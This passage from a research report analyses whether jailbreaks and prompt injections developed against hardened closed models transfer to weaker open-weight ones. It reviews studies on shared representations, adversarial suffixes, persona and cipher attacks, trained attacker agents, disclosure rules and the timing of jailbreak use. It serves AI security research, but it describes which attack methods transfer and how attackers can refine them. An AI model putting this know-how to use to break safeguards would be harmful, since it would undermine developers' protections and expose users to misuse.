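Models from the same developer also tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, as with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Some of the apparent transfer from strong to weak models could therefore be transfer between models from the same developer. That cannot explain Opus's row in the later contest's results, because the targets there came from nine developers.

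The two contests are not independent evidence, because the same company ran both on the same platform, several of the same researchers analysed both, and entrants in either contest could reuse an attack from one model on the next.

### Jailbreaks

The best evidence on jailbreaks comes from Xu and colleagues, and it is less favourable to the inheritance view. They used 13 published attack methods to build prompts against four source models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tested the prompts on three fairly small open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. On average, the best method succeeded on these targets 43% of the time and the worst method 4%.

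Xu and colleagues pool the results for their four source models, so Claude and Qwen can't be compared as sources. Their definition of transfer also appears to count every prompt built against a source model, including those that failed on it, whereas Gray Swan reran only attacks that had succeeded. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable.

It is possible, though, to compare how well each method did against a robust model with how well its prompts transferred:

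| Attack method | Success on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average success on the three small targets |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 79.5% | 32.3% |
| CipherChat | 42.5% | 3.7% |
| CodeAttacker | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.5% | 30.6% |
| PAP | 15.0% | 35.8% |
| LLM-Adaptive | 5.0% | 43.4% |

The method that transferred best hardly worked on Claude and never worked on o1-mini, the other robust model in Xu and colleagues' tests. CipherChat did far better on Claude, but its prompts were nearly useless on the small models. If jailbreaks differed only in overall strength, the methods that worked better on Claude would also have transferred better. The comparison is limited because it covers whole methods, not individual prompts, and most methods write new prompts for each model. Still, a method that Claude largely resisted worked better on the three small models than the one that beat Claude most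 often.

The inheritance view also seems to get less support than it first seemed to from the finding that prompts from three methods did better on a second model than on the first. That finding rests on the transfer ratio, a method's success rate on the target divided by its success rate on the source. DrAttack had the highest average ratio, 2.62, yet its prompts succeeded on the targets only 11.4% of the time, while in the main tests the method succeeded on the four source models 26% of the time on average. The average ratio can still be high because a very low success rate on one source can produce a very large ratio. DrAttack worked on Claude only 2.5% of the time, so if its prompts from Claude succeeded on the targets at the overall rate of 11.4%, that source alone would contribute a ratio of about 4.6. The other two methods show the same pattern, with transfer rates of 28% and 23% against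 average source rates of 39% and 44%.

A prompt that fails on Claude may well work on a small open-weight model, because the small model is easier to attack. This would be true even if targeting Claude first did nothing to improve the prompt.

### How far the injection results carry over

Gray Swan's earlier contest included direct attacks, in which the user tries to make the agent break its rules. These are close to jailbreaks, so the strong-to-weak transfer in the combined data is some reason to expect it for jailbreaks too. But Zou and colleagues do not split the transfer results by type of attack, and the two types had different success rates. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect injections 27.1%. The gap remained in the scenarios about prohibited content, which most resemble ordinary jailbreaking, where direct attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time and indirect injections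 15.9%.

Hardening against injections and hardening against jailbreaks also train different skills. A model resists an injection by recognising whose instructions count, often when the requested action is harmless in itself, such as marking an email as read. It resists a jailbreak by recognising that the request is dangerous no matter who makes it. A developer can be good at one and poor at the other, so a model that is weaker than another against injections may be stronger against jailbreaks.

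The most serious obstacle is that the late 2025 competition ran without extra filters, whereas closed models rely heavily on safety classifiers to stop the most dangerous jailbreaks. An attack on such a system may succeed by hiding from the classifier, which doesn't help against an open-weight copy that has none. *CounterSteer* (2026), a paper on defending against injections, replayed injections from a public challenge on two open-weight models, gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B, that had not been the original targets. Only 7% worked, but removing two short warnings that the challenge had put in the prompt raised this to 25%. Fake conversation turns and forged tool commands accounted for at least 90% of the successes on each model, and 62 attacks worked on both models, where chance would predict 8. Most of the attacks in the collection, however, used encoding and other disguises to get past a detector,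 and those succeeded about 0.4% of the time.

If jailbreaks behave the same way, how hardening affects weaker models depends on which part of a system the developer hardens. An attack that overcomes the model's own training has a fair chance of working on other models, but an attack that mainly evades a classifier may be of little use against a model without one.

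## Why attacks transfer and when they do not

A prompt that breaks one company's model sometimes breaks another's, even though the models have different weights and safety training. The best-supported explanation is that models trained on similar text represent it in similar ways, and that some attacks exploit what those representations share. This also helps explain why many attacks fail to transfer, including some that researchers made on the most robust models they had.

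### Similar models fall to similar attacks

Angell and colleagues tested this explanation on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The final version of their paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, covers 33 kinds of jailbreak. Angell (2026) said in a talk that they applied each kind to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to every prompt from every model, about two million in all. Another model scored the answers, and a jailbreak's strength on a given model is its average score. Collecting ten answers mattered because, for nearly one prompt in five, the same model's answers ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest.

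To measure similarity, the researchers ran about 10,000 harmless instructions through each model. They recorded the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) at the end of each instruction, at a layer in the middle or later part of the network. For each instruction, they then listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. The similarity score is the share of entries that two models' lists have in common. Random lists would score about 0.01, while real pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5. Because the method compares lists rather than raw numbers, it works for models of different sizes.

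Jailbreaks transferred better between more similar models, and stronger jailbreaks transferred better than weaker ones. Angell called the correlation with similarity loose, but it was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and no highly similar pair had low transfer. If the trend continues at larger sizes, open-weight models will become more exposed to attacks found on frontier models as the gap between them narrows, but the study included no frontier models.

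Similarity between two models is symmetric, so it cannot explain why attacks developed against Opus worked on Qwen3 VL in the Gray Swan competition while attacks developed against Qwen3 VL failed on Opus. That difference has to come from the strength of the attacks or the robustness of the targets.

The measure may also fail to detect hardening. Someone at Angell's talk pointed out that a Llama model represents text in almost the same way before and after refusal training, though the training greatly changes what it refuses. Angell accepted that such a counterexample is possible, but argued that finding a correlation on harmless prompts alone makes the result stronger. Even so, a hardened model and an unhardened one could get a high similarity score while differing in the behaviour an attacker cares about.

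### Making two models more alike

A correlation could arise because related models share training data, so the researchers also changed similarity directly. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). For three pairs of models, they trained the student on the teacher's answers to only harmless instructions. They added 5,120 refusals written by the student itself, because this kind of training otherwise destroys a model's safeguards.

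Training Qwen 2.5 14B with Gemma 2 27B as its teacher raised their similarity the most, from 0.28 to 0.42. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked more often on the teacher. The increase was modest for a fixed set of jailbreaks. When the researchers used a search program to build attacks against the student, transfer rose only slightly for the smallest pair, by almost half for the next and by more for the largest. This is good evidence that similarity contributes to transfer, though it comes from three pairs and one training recipe.

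The experiment measured transfer from a smaller student up to a larger teacher. If similarity drives transfer, attacks found on the teacher should also work better on the student, which would concern any open-weight developer who trains on a closed model's answers. But one result in the same experiment suggests that a student may also pick up its teacher's resistance. A well-known jailbreak that gives the model an amoral character to play scored almost 0.9 out of 1 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen began to refuse it after learning from Llama 3.1 8B, which resists that jailbreak. Angell warned against drawing large conclusions from this because the team had looked at only one jailbreak, chosen for its unusually large gap between models.

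### Ordinary language transfers better than codes

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that, among 33 kinds of jailbreak, persona-style attacks transferred far more often than cipher attacks. The paper's persona-style attacks include rewriting a harmful request so that it seems to come from an authority or serve an educational purpose. A cipher attack disguises the letters of the request, for instance by removing the vowels. The researchers think plain language acts on representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models.

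The target model's capability probably affects transfer too. Angell noted that a model may misunderstand a disguised request and give a harmless answer to a different question. A cipher that gets past a strong model may therefore fail on a weaker one that cannot decode it. This could explain why, in Xu and colleagues' experiments, CipherChat did well against Claude 3.7 Sonnet but rarely worked on small open-weight models. PAP, which rewrites requests persuasively, showed the opposite pattern.

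*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) describes plain-language attacks that transferred from closed models to open-weight ones. A program repeatedly varied persona descriptions and selected among them using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The resulting prompts also lowered refusal rates on Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3. One developed on GPT-4o-mini cut refusals by 50% on Qwen, and adding these personas to PAP raised its success rate by 10–30% on various models. The refusal figures may overstate the danger, since a model can answer without helping. They also don't show whether a persona developed on Qwen itself would have done better.

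Even the best plain-language attacks are far from universal. The amoral-character jailbreak in Angell's talk was very effective on only three to six of the 20 models.

### How a suffix suppresses refusal

Adversarial suffixes show in more detail what makes an attack strong. They are strings of apparent nonsense added to the end of a harmful request. A search program finds them by swapping fragments of text until the model becomes likely to comply. The program needs the model's weights to work out which swaps will help.

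Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small open-weight models. They then tried the suffixes on requests they were not made for. To explain the results, they used the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Activity further along this direction makes refusal more likely.

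They examined three quantities:

- **Refusal connectivity** is how far a request lies along the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix. Writing *a* for the model's activity on the request and *r* for the refusal direction, it equals *a · r*.
- **Suffix push** is how far the suffix moves the model away from refusal. If *a′* is the activity with the suffix added, the push is *a · r − a′ · r*.
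- **Orthogonal shift** is how much the suffix changes the activity in all other directions.

Push was the best predictor of success on three of the models. In a statistical model that included all three quantities, a one-standard-deviation increase in push was associated with about 21 times higher odds of success on Qwen 2.5 and three times higher odds on Llama 3.2. On Vicuna, refusal connectivity mattered more. The similarity in meaning between two requests was only weakly related to whether a suffix made for one worked on the other.

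Ball and colleagues also changed the search program to favour a large push. At the best setting, this raised the share of suffix-request pairs that succeeded on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1%. Both rates are low, but the increase suggests that push helps cause success.

Different kinds of jailbreak may work through a similar mechanism. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) reports that effective jailbreaks noticeably weaken a model's internal representation of a prompt as harmful. A correction derived from one class of jailbreak also weakened others with quite different wording. If models detect harm in similar ways, an attack that suppresses detection strongly enough in one has a fair chance of suppressing it in another.

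Suffixes made on the better-aligned Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama, but this is weak evidence for the inheritance view. Qwen was the easiest of the four models to break with suffixes and Llama 3.2 the hardest, so almost any set of suffixes would do better on Qwen than on Llama.

### Attacks on the input and attacks on the internals

An attacker with a model's weights can alter its internal representations directly as it runs, without using text. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on the input can transfer between models, whereas attacks on internal representations usually cannot.

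Their proof uses two hypothetical networks that give the same output for every input. The first turns an input *x* into a list of *H* numbers, *φ(x)*, and outputs the weighted sum *w · φ(x)*. The second holds the same information in rotated coordinates, and its weights cancel the rotation.

1. An attacker who changes the input changes both outputs equally, because the networks compute the same function. The attack transfers perfectly.
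2. An attacker who instead adds a disturbance *δ* to the internal numbers changes the first output by *w · δ*. The same disturbance changes the second output by *w · Qδ*, where *Q* is the rotation.
3. If the rotation is random, the most damaging disturbance for the first network has an effect on the second that averages only about √(2/π*H*) of the original size. With 4,096 internal numbers, that is 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

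The proof that input attacks can transfer assumes that the two networks behave identically. A hardened model and a weak one behave differently on the requests that attacks target, so the proof does not show that attacks will transfer between them.

The experiments mostly matched the theory. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to an image's pixels fooled the other classifiers about as often as the classifier they were made on, but changes to the internal layers worked much less well on the other classifiers. For language models, they used soft prompts, which are sequences of numbers that don't correspond to actual words and are fed directly into the model. These could jailbreak the model they were made on but had almost no effect on unrelated models.

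Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on different data. These versions had nearly identical internal representations. Their average cosine similarity (a measure of alignment with a maximum of 1) was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

An outsider can attack a closed model only through its inputs, so under this theory an outsider's jailbreak could still transfer to open-weight models. A developer can also attack its own model's internals during hardening, but even if those attacks leak, they should be almost useless against another company's model. They would be dangerous to an open-weight model only if it were closely related to the model they were made on. For the same reason, an internal attack on a popular open-weight model may work on many versions fine-tuned from it.

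### Images that would not transfer

The largest failure to find transfer involves vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 of these models. They optimised the pixels of an image until it jailbroke one model or a group of models, then tried it on others. The images almost never worked on the other models, even when source and target shared a vision component or a language model. Whether the language model had gone through safety training made no difference either, so even weakly defended models were rarely jailbroken by images made on other models.

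Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between models that had the same starting point but slightly different training data, and between snapshots of one model at different stages of training. They could improve transfer to a chosen target by attacking a large group of models very similar to it.

Gupta and colleagues think images fail to transfer because they behave like internal attacks. A vision-language model typically uses a projector to convert an image into numbers its language model can use, and each model's projector does this differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of their paper, contrasts this with text, which enters in a discrete form that models share. As a check, they made text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tried each on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign of better transfer to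 models built on the same language model. In the 2024 version of *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks*, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may also fail to transfer because they have so many adjustable pixels that the search can fit them too closely to one model.

These results concern images with finely tuned pixels. They say little about a picture that simply contains a written instruction.

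### A robust source that gave poor attacks

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), a study of suffix attacks on 13 open-weight models, counts against any general rule that robust models yield better attacks. Six of the models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, were trained for safety by preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Several of these six had also been through extensive human red-teaming. The other seven models had not had this safety training.

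The researchers ran the search program for up to 24 hours at a time on each of the six robust models and on three pairs of them. No model or pair produced suffixes that transferred consistently to other models. Suffixes made on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed even on the 13-billion version, and vice versa.

This is weaker evidence about downward transfer than it may seem. The detailed comparison covers only robust targets, so it mainly tests transfer between robust models. Many of the suffixes also barely worked on the models they were made on. Those made on the larger Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points. Of three suffixes made on both Llama 2 models together, two got no harmful answers from either model.

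Angell and colleagues' finding about strength helps explain this. A robust model is a useful source only if the attacker breaks it. A failed search produces a weak attack, however robust the model. Hardening can therefore reduce the number of transferable attacks a method produces, even if the few that succeed are unusually strong.

Attacks transferred much better to weaker targets. Meade and colleagues tried suffixes from 21 sources and found high transfer to some models that had learned safety only by imitating good answers. They trained one such model on the answers of Llama 2 7B. On ordinary harmful requests, it seemed almost as safe as the original, answering an average of 0.2% harmfully, compared with none for Llama 2. But suffixes made on it began to work within the first few steps of the search, while those made on Llama 2 still did not work after 100. An open-weight developer who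 trains on a hardened model's answers may therefore copy its refusals without copying its robustness. Qwen's new resistance to the amoral-character jailbreak is consistent with this, because resisting a fixed prompt is much easier than resisting a search aimed at the new model.

Preference optimisation did not guarantee robustness either. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model that way, and it broke as easily as a version trained by imitation. They suspect that the model was too small or had too little training data.

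### Using open-weight models to attack closed ones

Early interest in transfer between language models focused mostly on attacks that carried over from open-weight models to stronger closed ones. In 2023, Andy Zou and others developed prompt suffixes on open-weight models such as Vicuna and used them to jailbreak closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude. Many people concluded that anyone with modest computing power could use free models to prepare attacks on the best-known commercial ones.

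Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They caution that OpenAI may have patched its models or added filters since the original tests. They also matched the original results on most of the open-weight models they rechecked, so they attribute their more pessimistic conclusion to the wider range of models they tested. Similarity between models may also have inflated the early results, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it closely related to GPT-3.5.

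*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* also reports that attacks made on open-weight models do not work consistently on closed ones. It attributes this to the attacks being fitted too closely to the source model. The added text draws the source model's attention away from the words that reveal a harmful purpose, but the target model's attention returns to those words, and it refuses. Angell said in 2026 that suffix attacks no longer work well on most current models.

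Plain-language attacks can still transfer from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family. The persona developed on GPT-4o-mini cut refusals on GPT-4o by 70%. Transfer looks unlikely between unrelated models with a wide gap in robustness. For example, the attacks on Qwen3 VL failed on Opus.

Attackers therefore cannot rely on attacks developed on an open-weight model to work on a well-hardened closed one. They could attack the closed model directly, though Angell noted that its developer may ban them. Or they could use distillation to make an open-weight model more like the closed one and develop attacks on that. Angell and colleagues' experiment suggests that this helps, but they have not tried it on a heavily defended commercial system.

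### Which attacks are likely to transfer downward

An attack found on a hardened model is most likely to work on a weaker one if it uses ordinary language, exploits a general tendency such as following any instruction that looks legitimate, and requires no skill that the weaker model lacks. Many prompt injections meet these conditions, which may be why attacks in the Gray Swan competition transferred so often from hardened models to weaker ones. Transfer is also more likely when the models are closely related, such as when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

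Machine-optimised strings, tuned images and ciphers are unlikely to transfer, even when they were developed against a very robust model. Attacks fitted to one system are also unlikely to transfer, including many that OpenAI's early attacker model tailored to particular defenders.

Hardening may favour attacks that transfer. If current models resist most suffixes but still comply when given a persuasive cover story, the attacks that survive hardening will tend to be in plain language. This tendency is too weak to rely on, since CipherChat worked much better than persuasion on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. How an attack works is therefore a better predictor of whether it threatens open-weight models than the robustness of the model it was found on.

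## Whether hardening creates the stronger attacks and whether they get out

An attack that beats a hardened model and also works on weaker ones counts against hardening only if nobody would have found it without hardening and it reaches someone willing to misuse it. Hardening has clearly prompted some new attack methods, but general progress in AI makes many similar ones possible anyway. In the clearest cases of leaks, outsiders found an attack themselves and chose to publish it.

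### What survives a new round of hardening

*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) describes a routine test at 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI systems. 0DIN tests every new model on release against its catalogue of known jailbreaks. Of these jailbreaks, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN finished testing it, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum.

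All eleven jailbreaks existed before Fable 5 came out, so hardening Fable 5 did not create them. It separated them from weaker ones, much as the stronger model did in the toy example of 1,000 attacks. Earlier rounds of hardening may still have helped create them, since some of the people who found them were probably trying to beat earlier Claude models.

Sorting is useful to attackers in itself. Anyone who learns which eleven survived knows what to try first on an unfamiliar model.

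### Effort and money

The case that hardening creates attacks is stronger where a defence has made the old methods useless. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested, but Davies, who leads its red team, says better safeguards have made jailbreaks much harder to build. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If handwritten prompts still broke those systems easily, UK AISI would have had less reason to automate.

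Developers also use a lot of computing power to attack their own models. According to the security company Penligent's summary of the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs for automated red-teaming, or about a month on 1,000 of those chips. The news site Forkast describes the purpose as automated jailbreak discovery. OpenAI also had four private red-teaming organisations attack the model. OpenAI would not search for jailbreaks on this scale if it did not intend to fix them, so hardening is the direct cause of whatever attacks the search found.

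It is harder to say how much attack work by outsiders depends on hardening. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, the July 2026 blog post on when attackers use what they find, points instead to growing model capabilities, which make models more valuable to misuse and attackers more willing to pay for jailbreaks. It adds that people with the relevant skills, such as cybersecurity experts, may not bother with jailbreaks until models can do something they need. On this account, attackers would improve even if safeguards stayed the same, although weak safeguards would give them less to overcome.

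Attack research on open-weight models also gets direct funding. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that when OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it announced a $500,000 challenge to find new risks in them. Researchers would still have attacked gpt-oss if closed models had been hardened less.

### Trained attacker models

In September 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that it had used reinforcement learning to train small open-weight models as attackers, which it called investigator agents. In outline, an agent writes a prompt, sees how the target responds, and earns a reward when the response achieves the prompt's goal. Across 48 harmful tasks, the agents succeeded 78% to 92% of the time against three frontier models of that period.

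Those targets are now old, and 0DIN's counts suggest that newer models resist known jailbreaks much better. But old prompts are easier to resist than an attacker that can adapt. OpenAI's GPT-Red provides better evidence of how trained attackers perform against recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained against GPT-Red, resisted most attacks of a kind that had almost always worked on GPT-5.1. Developers can evidently make a model more resistant to an attacker by training it on that attacker's output, but we can infer little from this about how well other models would resist the same attacker.

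Transluce needed little to make its agents for open-weight models, since it started from small models that anyone can download. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) similarly concludes that off-the-shelf open-weight models could learn to attack other AI agents just by interacting with a test environment. The general method is available to others even if GPT-Red stays secret.

Some attackers need no special training. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, gave ordinary reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak other models, then let them plan and carry out the attacks without supervision. The success rate across all combinations of models was 97.14%. This pooled figure can hide large differences between targets, so the most robust target may have been jailbroken less often. The result still shows that capable attackers can arise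 as a by-product of training models to reason better.

In *Claudini*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, AI agents improved the attack methods themselves. Researchers gave coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex a library of more than 30 earlier methods and a program that scored each new attempt under a fixed computing budget. The agents then worked through repeated rounds of designing and testing search programs. Their best methods achieved these results:

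| Target | Best earlier result | Best result from the agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear queries | Under 50% | Up to 80% |
| Meta's SecAlign 70B, on prompt injections | 82% | 100% |

Hardening and general progress both contributed to this outcome. The coding agents came from general progress, and the library came from years of research on breaking safeguards. Meta's work on resisting injections gave the researchers a robust target whose weights they could use. If Meta had never hardened the model, they would have had no reason to devise a better attack on it.

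### Why a tool may matter more than its prompts

A prompt that fits one model too closely can fail on a new one, but an attacker model can write another prompt. OpenAI's early attacker tailored many of its attacks to a single defender, yet it found ways past all nine defenders it trained against. The agents in *Claudini* developed their methods on models unrelated to the final targets. The methods still worked on those targets, though the particular strings they produce may not transfer between models.

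Retrying helps an attacker much more when it can write new prompts. Suppose a trained attacker writes prompts that each have an independent 10% chance of working on a weak model. With thirty prompts, it has a 96% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9³⁰). A single borrowed prompt might be more likely to work on the first try, but if the model refuses it for a consistent reason, repeating it thirty times achieves little.

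Open weights make this process easier. An attacker can test attacks on a private copy for as long as they like, with no developer to notice or ban them. The search programs in *Claudini* use the model's weights directly, so outsiders can run them on SecAlign or Qwen but not on Claude. Someone planting a prompt injection can refine it on their own copy and then use it against people whose agents run the same model. A leaked attacker model would therefore probably be a greater threat to open-weight models than a leaked collection of its prompts.

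However, the extra harm is limited because an ordinary attacker may already succeed often. If a free reasoning model can break a poorly defended target in 90% of cases, a perfect attacker can add only ten percentage points. A leak of something like GPT-Red would do the most harm to better-defended open-weight models, whose safeguards stop ordinary attackers but have never been tested against one trained at that scale.

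### Attacks that fit one closed system

Much of the work attackers do to get past hardening may have no value against an open-weight model. A closed system can have several layers of defense, and an attacker has to get past all of them. SecurityWeek reports that Fable 5 hands over to the less capable Opus 4.8 in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology. An attacker who wants Fable 5 itself to answer must both avoid triggering this switch and persuade the model to help.

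VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* also distinguishes getting a model past a refusal in conversation from defeating an external classifier. Tricks that defeat the classifier serve no purpose against a copy of Kimi or DeepSeek that runs without one, and disguising a request may confuse the weaker model.

Whether red-teaming produces attacks that work on open-weight models therefore depends partly on which defenses the team spends its time on. Suppose a red team spends 1,000 hours attacking a system that relies entirely on training the model to refuse. All of that time goes into learning how to make a language model comply. If the developer adds a strong classifier and the team spends 900 of those hours getting past it, only 100 hours go into techniques that might carry over to a bare model. If UK AISI's automated attack mainly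 defeats classifiers, it could be impressive but nearly irrelevant to someone with downloaded weights.

Two things weaken this consideration. First, a prompt that gets past a closed system's filters must still work on the underlying model, and the part that does this may transfer to open-weight models. Second, some operators of open-weight models do install filters, and the safety of their products then depends on how well those filters resist attack. The best method in *Claudini* beat GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open safeguard model, on up to 80% of the most dangerous queries. Better attacks on filters, including those developed to beat closed systems, could harm operators who rely on such a filter.

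### Gray Swan's release rule

Any attacks that hardening produces can harm weaker models only if attackers obtain them. After Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues limited access by publishing only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL but on no closed model. Participating developers privately received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, and only UK AISI and CAISI received the full set. The organisers also offered to evaluate models against the full benchmark on request, and described the most widely effective templates only in general terms to prevent misuse.

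The rule protects closed models but leaves Qwen3 VL exposed, because anyone can now read 95 attacks that worked on it, about a third of the 276 Qwen attacks in the benchmark. Other open-weight models may be exposed too, since the organisers screened the published attacks only for transfer to closed models.

The practical danger is probably small. Each attack targets a particular action in an invented scenario, so a criminal would have to adapt it to a real email account or code repository. The published attacks are also a poor source of techniques for attacking other models, because the organisers chose attacks that had failed to transfer.

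The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded on every other model at least 44% of the time, and they went only to Anthropic and the two government institutes. The rule therefore keeps private the attacks that would most help someone attacking an unknown model. This protects weaker models as well as strong ones, although the rule still exposes the vulnerabilities of one weak model, Qwen. Publishing nothing would have protected Qwen users better, but researchers unaffiliated with a laboratory would then have had no examples to build defences with.

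It is less clear that the rule helps open-weight developers. Gray Swan designed the scenarios with UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which made most of the open-weight models in the contest, are not on that list. If Gray Swan shares data only with partners, Alibaba's competitors may know more about attacks on Qwen3 VL than Alibaba does.

A release rule also has no effect on what the 464 entrants remember about their attacks, and those who wrote the most successful ones know which ideas to try next.

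### People who publish, sell or withhold

A large prize does not keep an attack secret if its finder cares more about publishing it. When OpenAI launched its $500,000 challenge for gpt-oss, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, published a jailbreak almost at once. Dataconomy noted that going public instead of reporting privately probably affected Pliny's eligibility for the challenge.

In July 2026 Pliny said that they had a technique that worked on all models, but withheld it because they were worried about "model bans". In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which helps explain the worry. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone in order to comply. Hall blames the order on a jailbreak that Pliny had posted days earlier. According to VPN Central, Anthropic said that the government gave it only verbal evidence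 of a possible narrow jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

The July claim calls for caution because outsiders cannot check it without the technique, and Anthropic had disputed Pliny's June claim about Fable 5. "Works on all models" could also mean only that the prompt gets a rude or mildly forbidden answer from every model, which is much less dangerous than getting every model to help with a cyberattack.

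If the claim is true, open-weight models are safer while Pliny keeps the technique private, because nobody can repair the copies already in use. But secrecy also keeps developers from learning how to defend their next models against it, and someone else may find the same technique and be less careful with it. Restricting models after public jailbreaks might make such secrecy more common, because people who like using those models would have a reason not to disclose jailbreaks.

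Others try to sell jailbreaks. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) found discussion of alleged jailbreaks for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within about a week of their release on 9 June, and offers of jailbreaks for Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on Telegram. This is evidence that likely misusers want jailbreaks, but poor evidence that working ones are for sale, since a seller can advertise a jailbreak that does not work. The advertised jailbreaks were also for Anthropic's closed models, which suggests that buyers wanted the abilities of the strongest models rather than ways to attack weaker ones.

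These cases all concern outsiders, who decide for themselves what to do with an attack. None involves material that escaped from a developer's own red team. Hardening affects the attacks themselves, and it also affects outsiders' decisions because it changes how long an attack is likely to keep working.

### When an attacker should wait

An attacker with a strong jailbreak for a closed model can use it now or save it for a more capable one. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* captures this choice in a simple model with three quantities:

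- *d* is how many months the attacker waits.
- *h* is the jailbreak's half-life, the time in which its chance of still working falls by half. Developers may improve their classifiers, somebody else may report the jailbreak, or it may fail on later models.
- *t* is the time in which the capability of AI models doubles.

The value of waiting, compared with a value of 1 for using the jailbreak today, is

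value = 2^(−*d*/*h*) × (1 + *d*/*t*).

The left-hand factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the right-hand factor is its value if it does. The post assumes that each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value, so a jailbreak that earns a criminal $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two.

Waiting pays as long as the value grows faster than the risk erodes it. At a delay of *d* months, the worth of a working jailbreak grows at a rate of 1/(*t* + *d*) per month, while its chance of working shrinks at a rate of (ln 2)/*h*. The best moment comes when these rates are equal:

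1/(*t* + *d*) = (ln 2)/*h*, so *d* = *h*/ln 2 − *t*.

If this gives a negative number, the attacker should act at once. For *t*, the post uses 4.3 months, which is roughly how long it has recently taken for the length of task that AI can complete to double, according to the evaluation organisation METR. The results depend heavily on the half-life:

| Half-life | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Value compared with using it today |
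|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If a jailbreak has a half-life of a year, the attacker does best to wait 13 months before using it, even though it will more likely than not have stopped working by then. The attacks outsiders can see today may therefore understate what attackers have. According to the post, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are already stockpiling jailbreaks, as others stockpile software exploits.

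No one knows the half-life. The post cites an estimate by Ablon and Bogart that previously unknown software flaws last a median of about five years before someone discovers and discloses them. A half-life that long would imply a wait of almost seven years, which seems implausible for models that developers replace every few months. 0DIN's counts suggest much faster decay. If its catalogue stayed roughly the same, 70% of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 also worked on Opus 4.8, but only 12% of those then worked on Fable 5. However, the catalogue contains only reported jailbreaks, and secret ones should last longer.

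The best time to use a jailbreak also depends on how quickly misuse becomes valuable, which the post acknowledges could be faster or slower than it assumes. If the value doubled whenever capability did, the attacker would gain by waiting indefinitely whenever *h* exceeded *t*, and should otherwise use the jailbreak immediately. If the value levelled off, long waits would make little sense. In both cases, short-lived jailbreaks are still worth using quickly.

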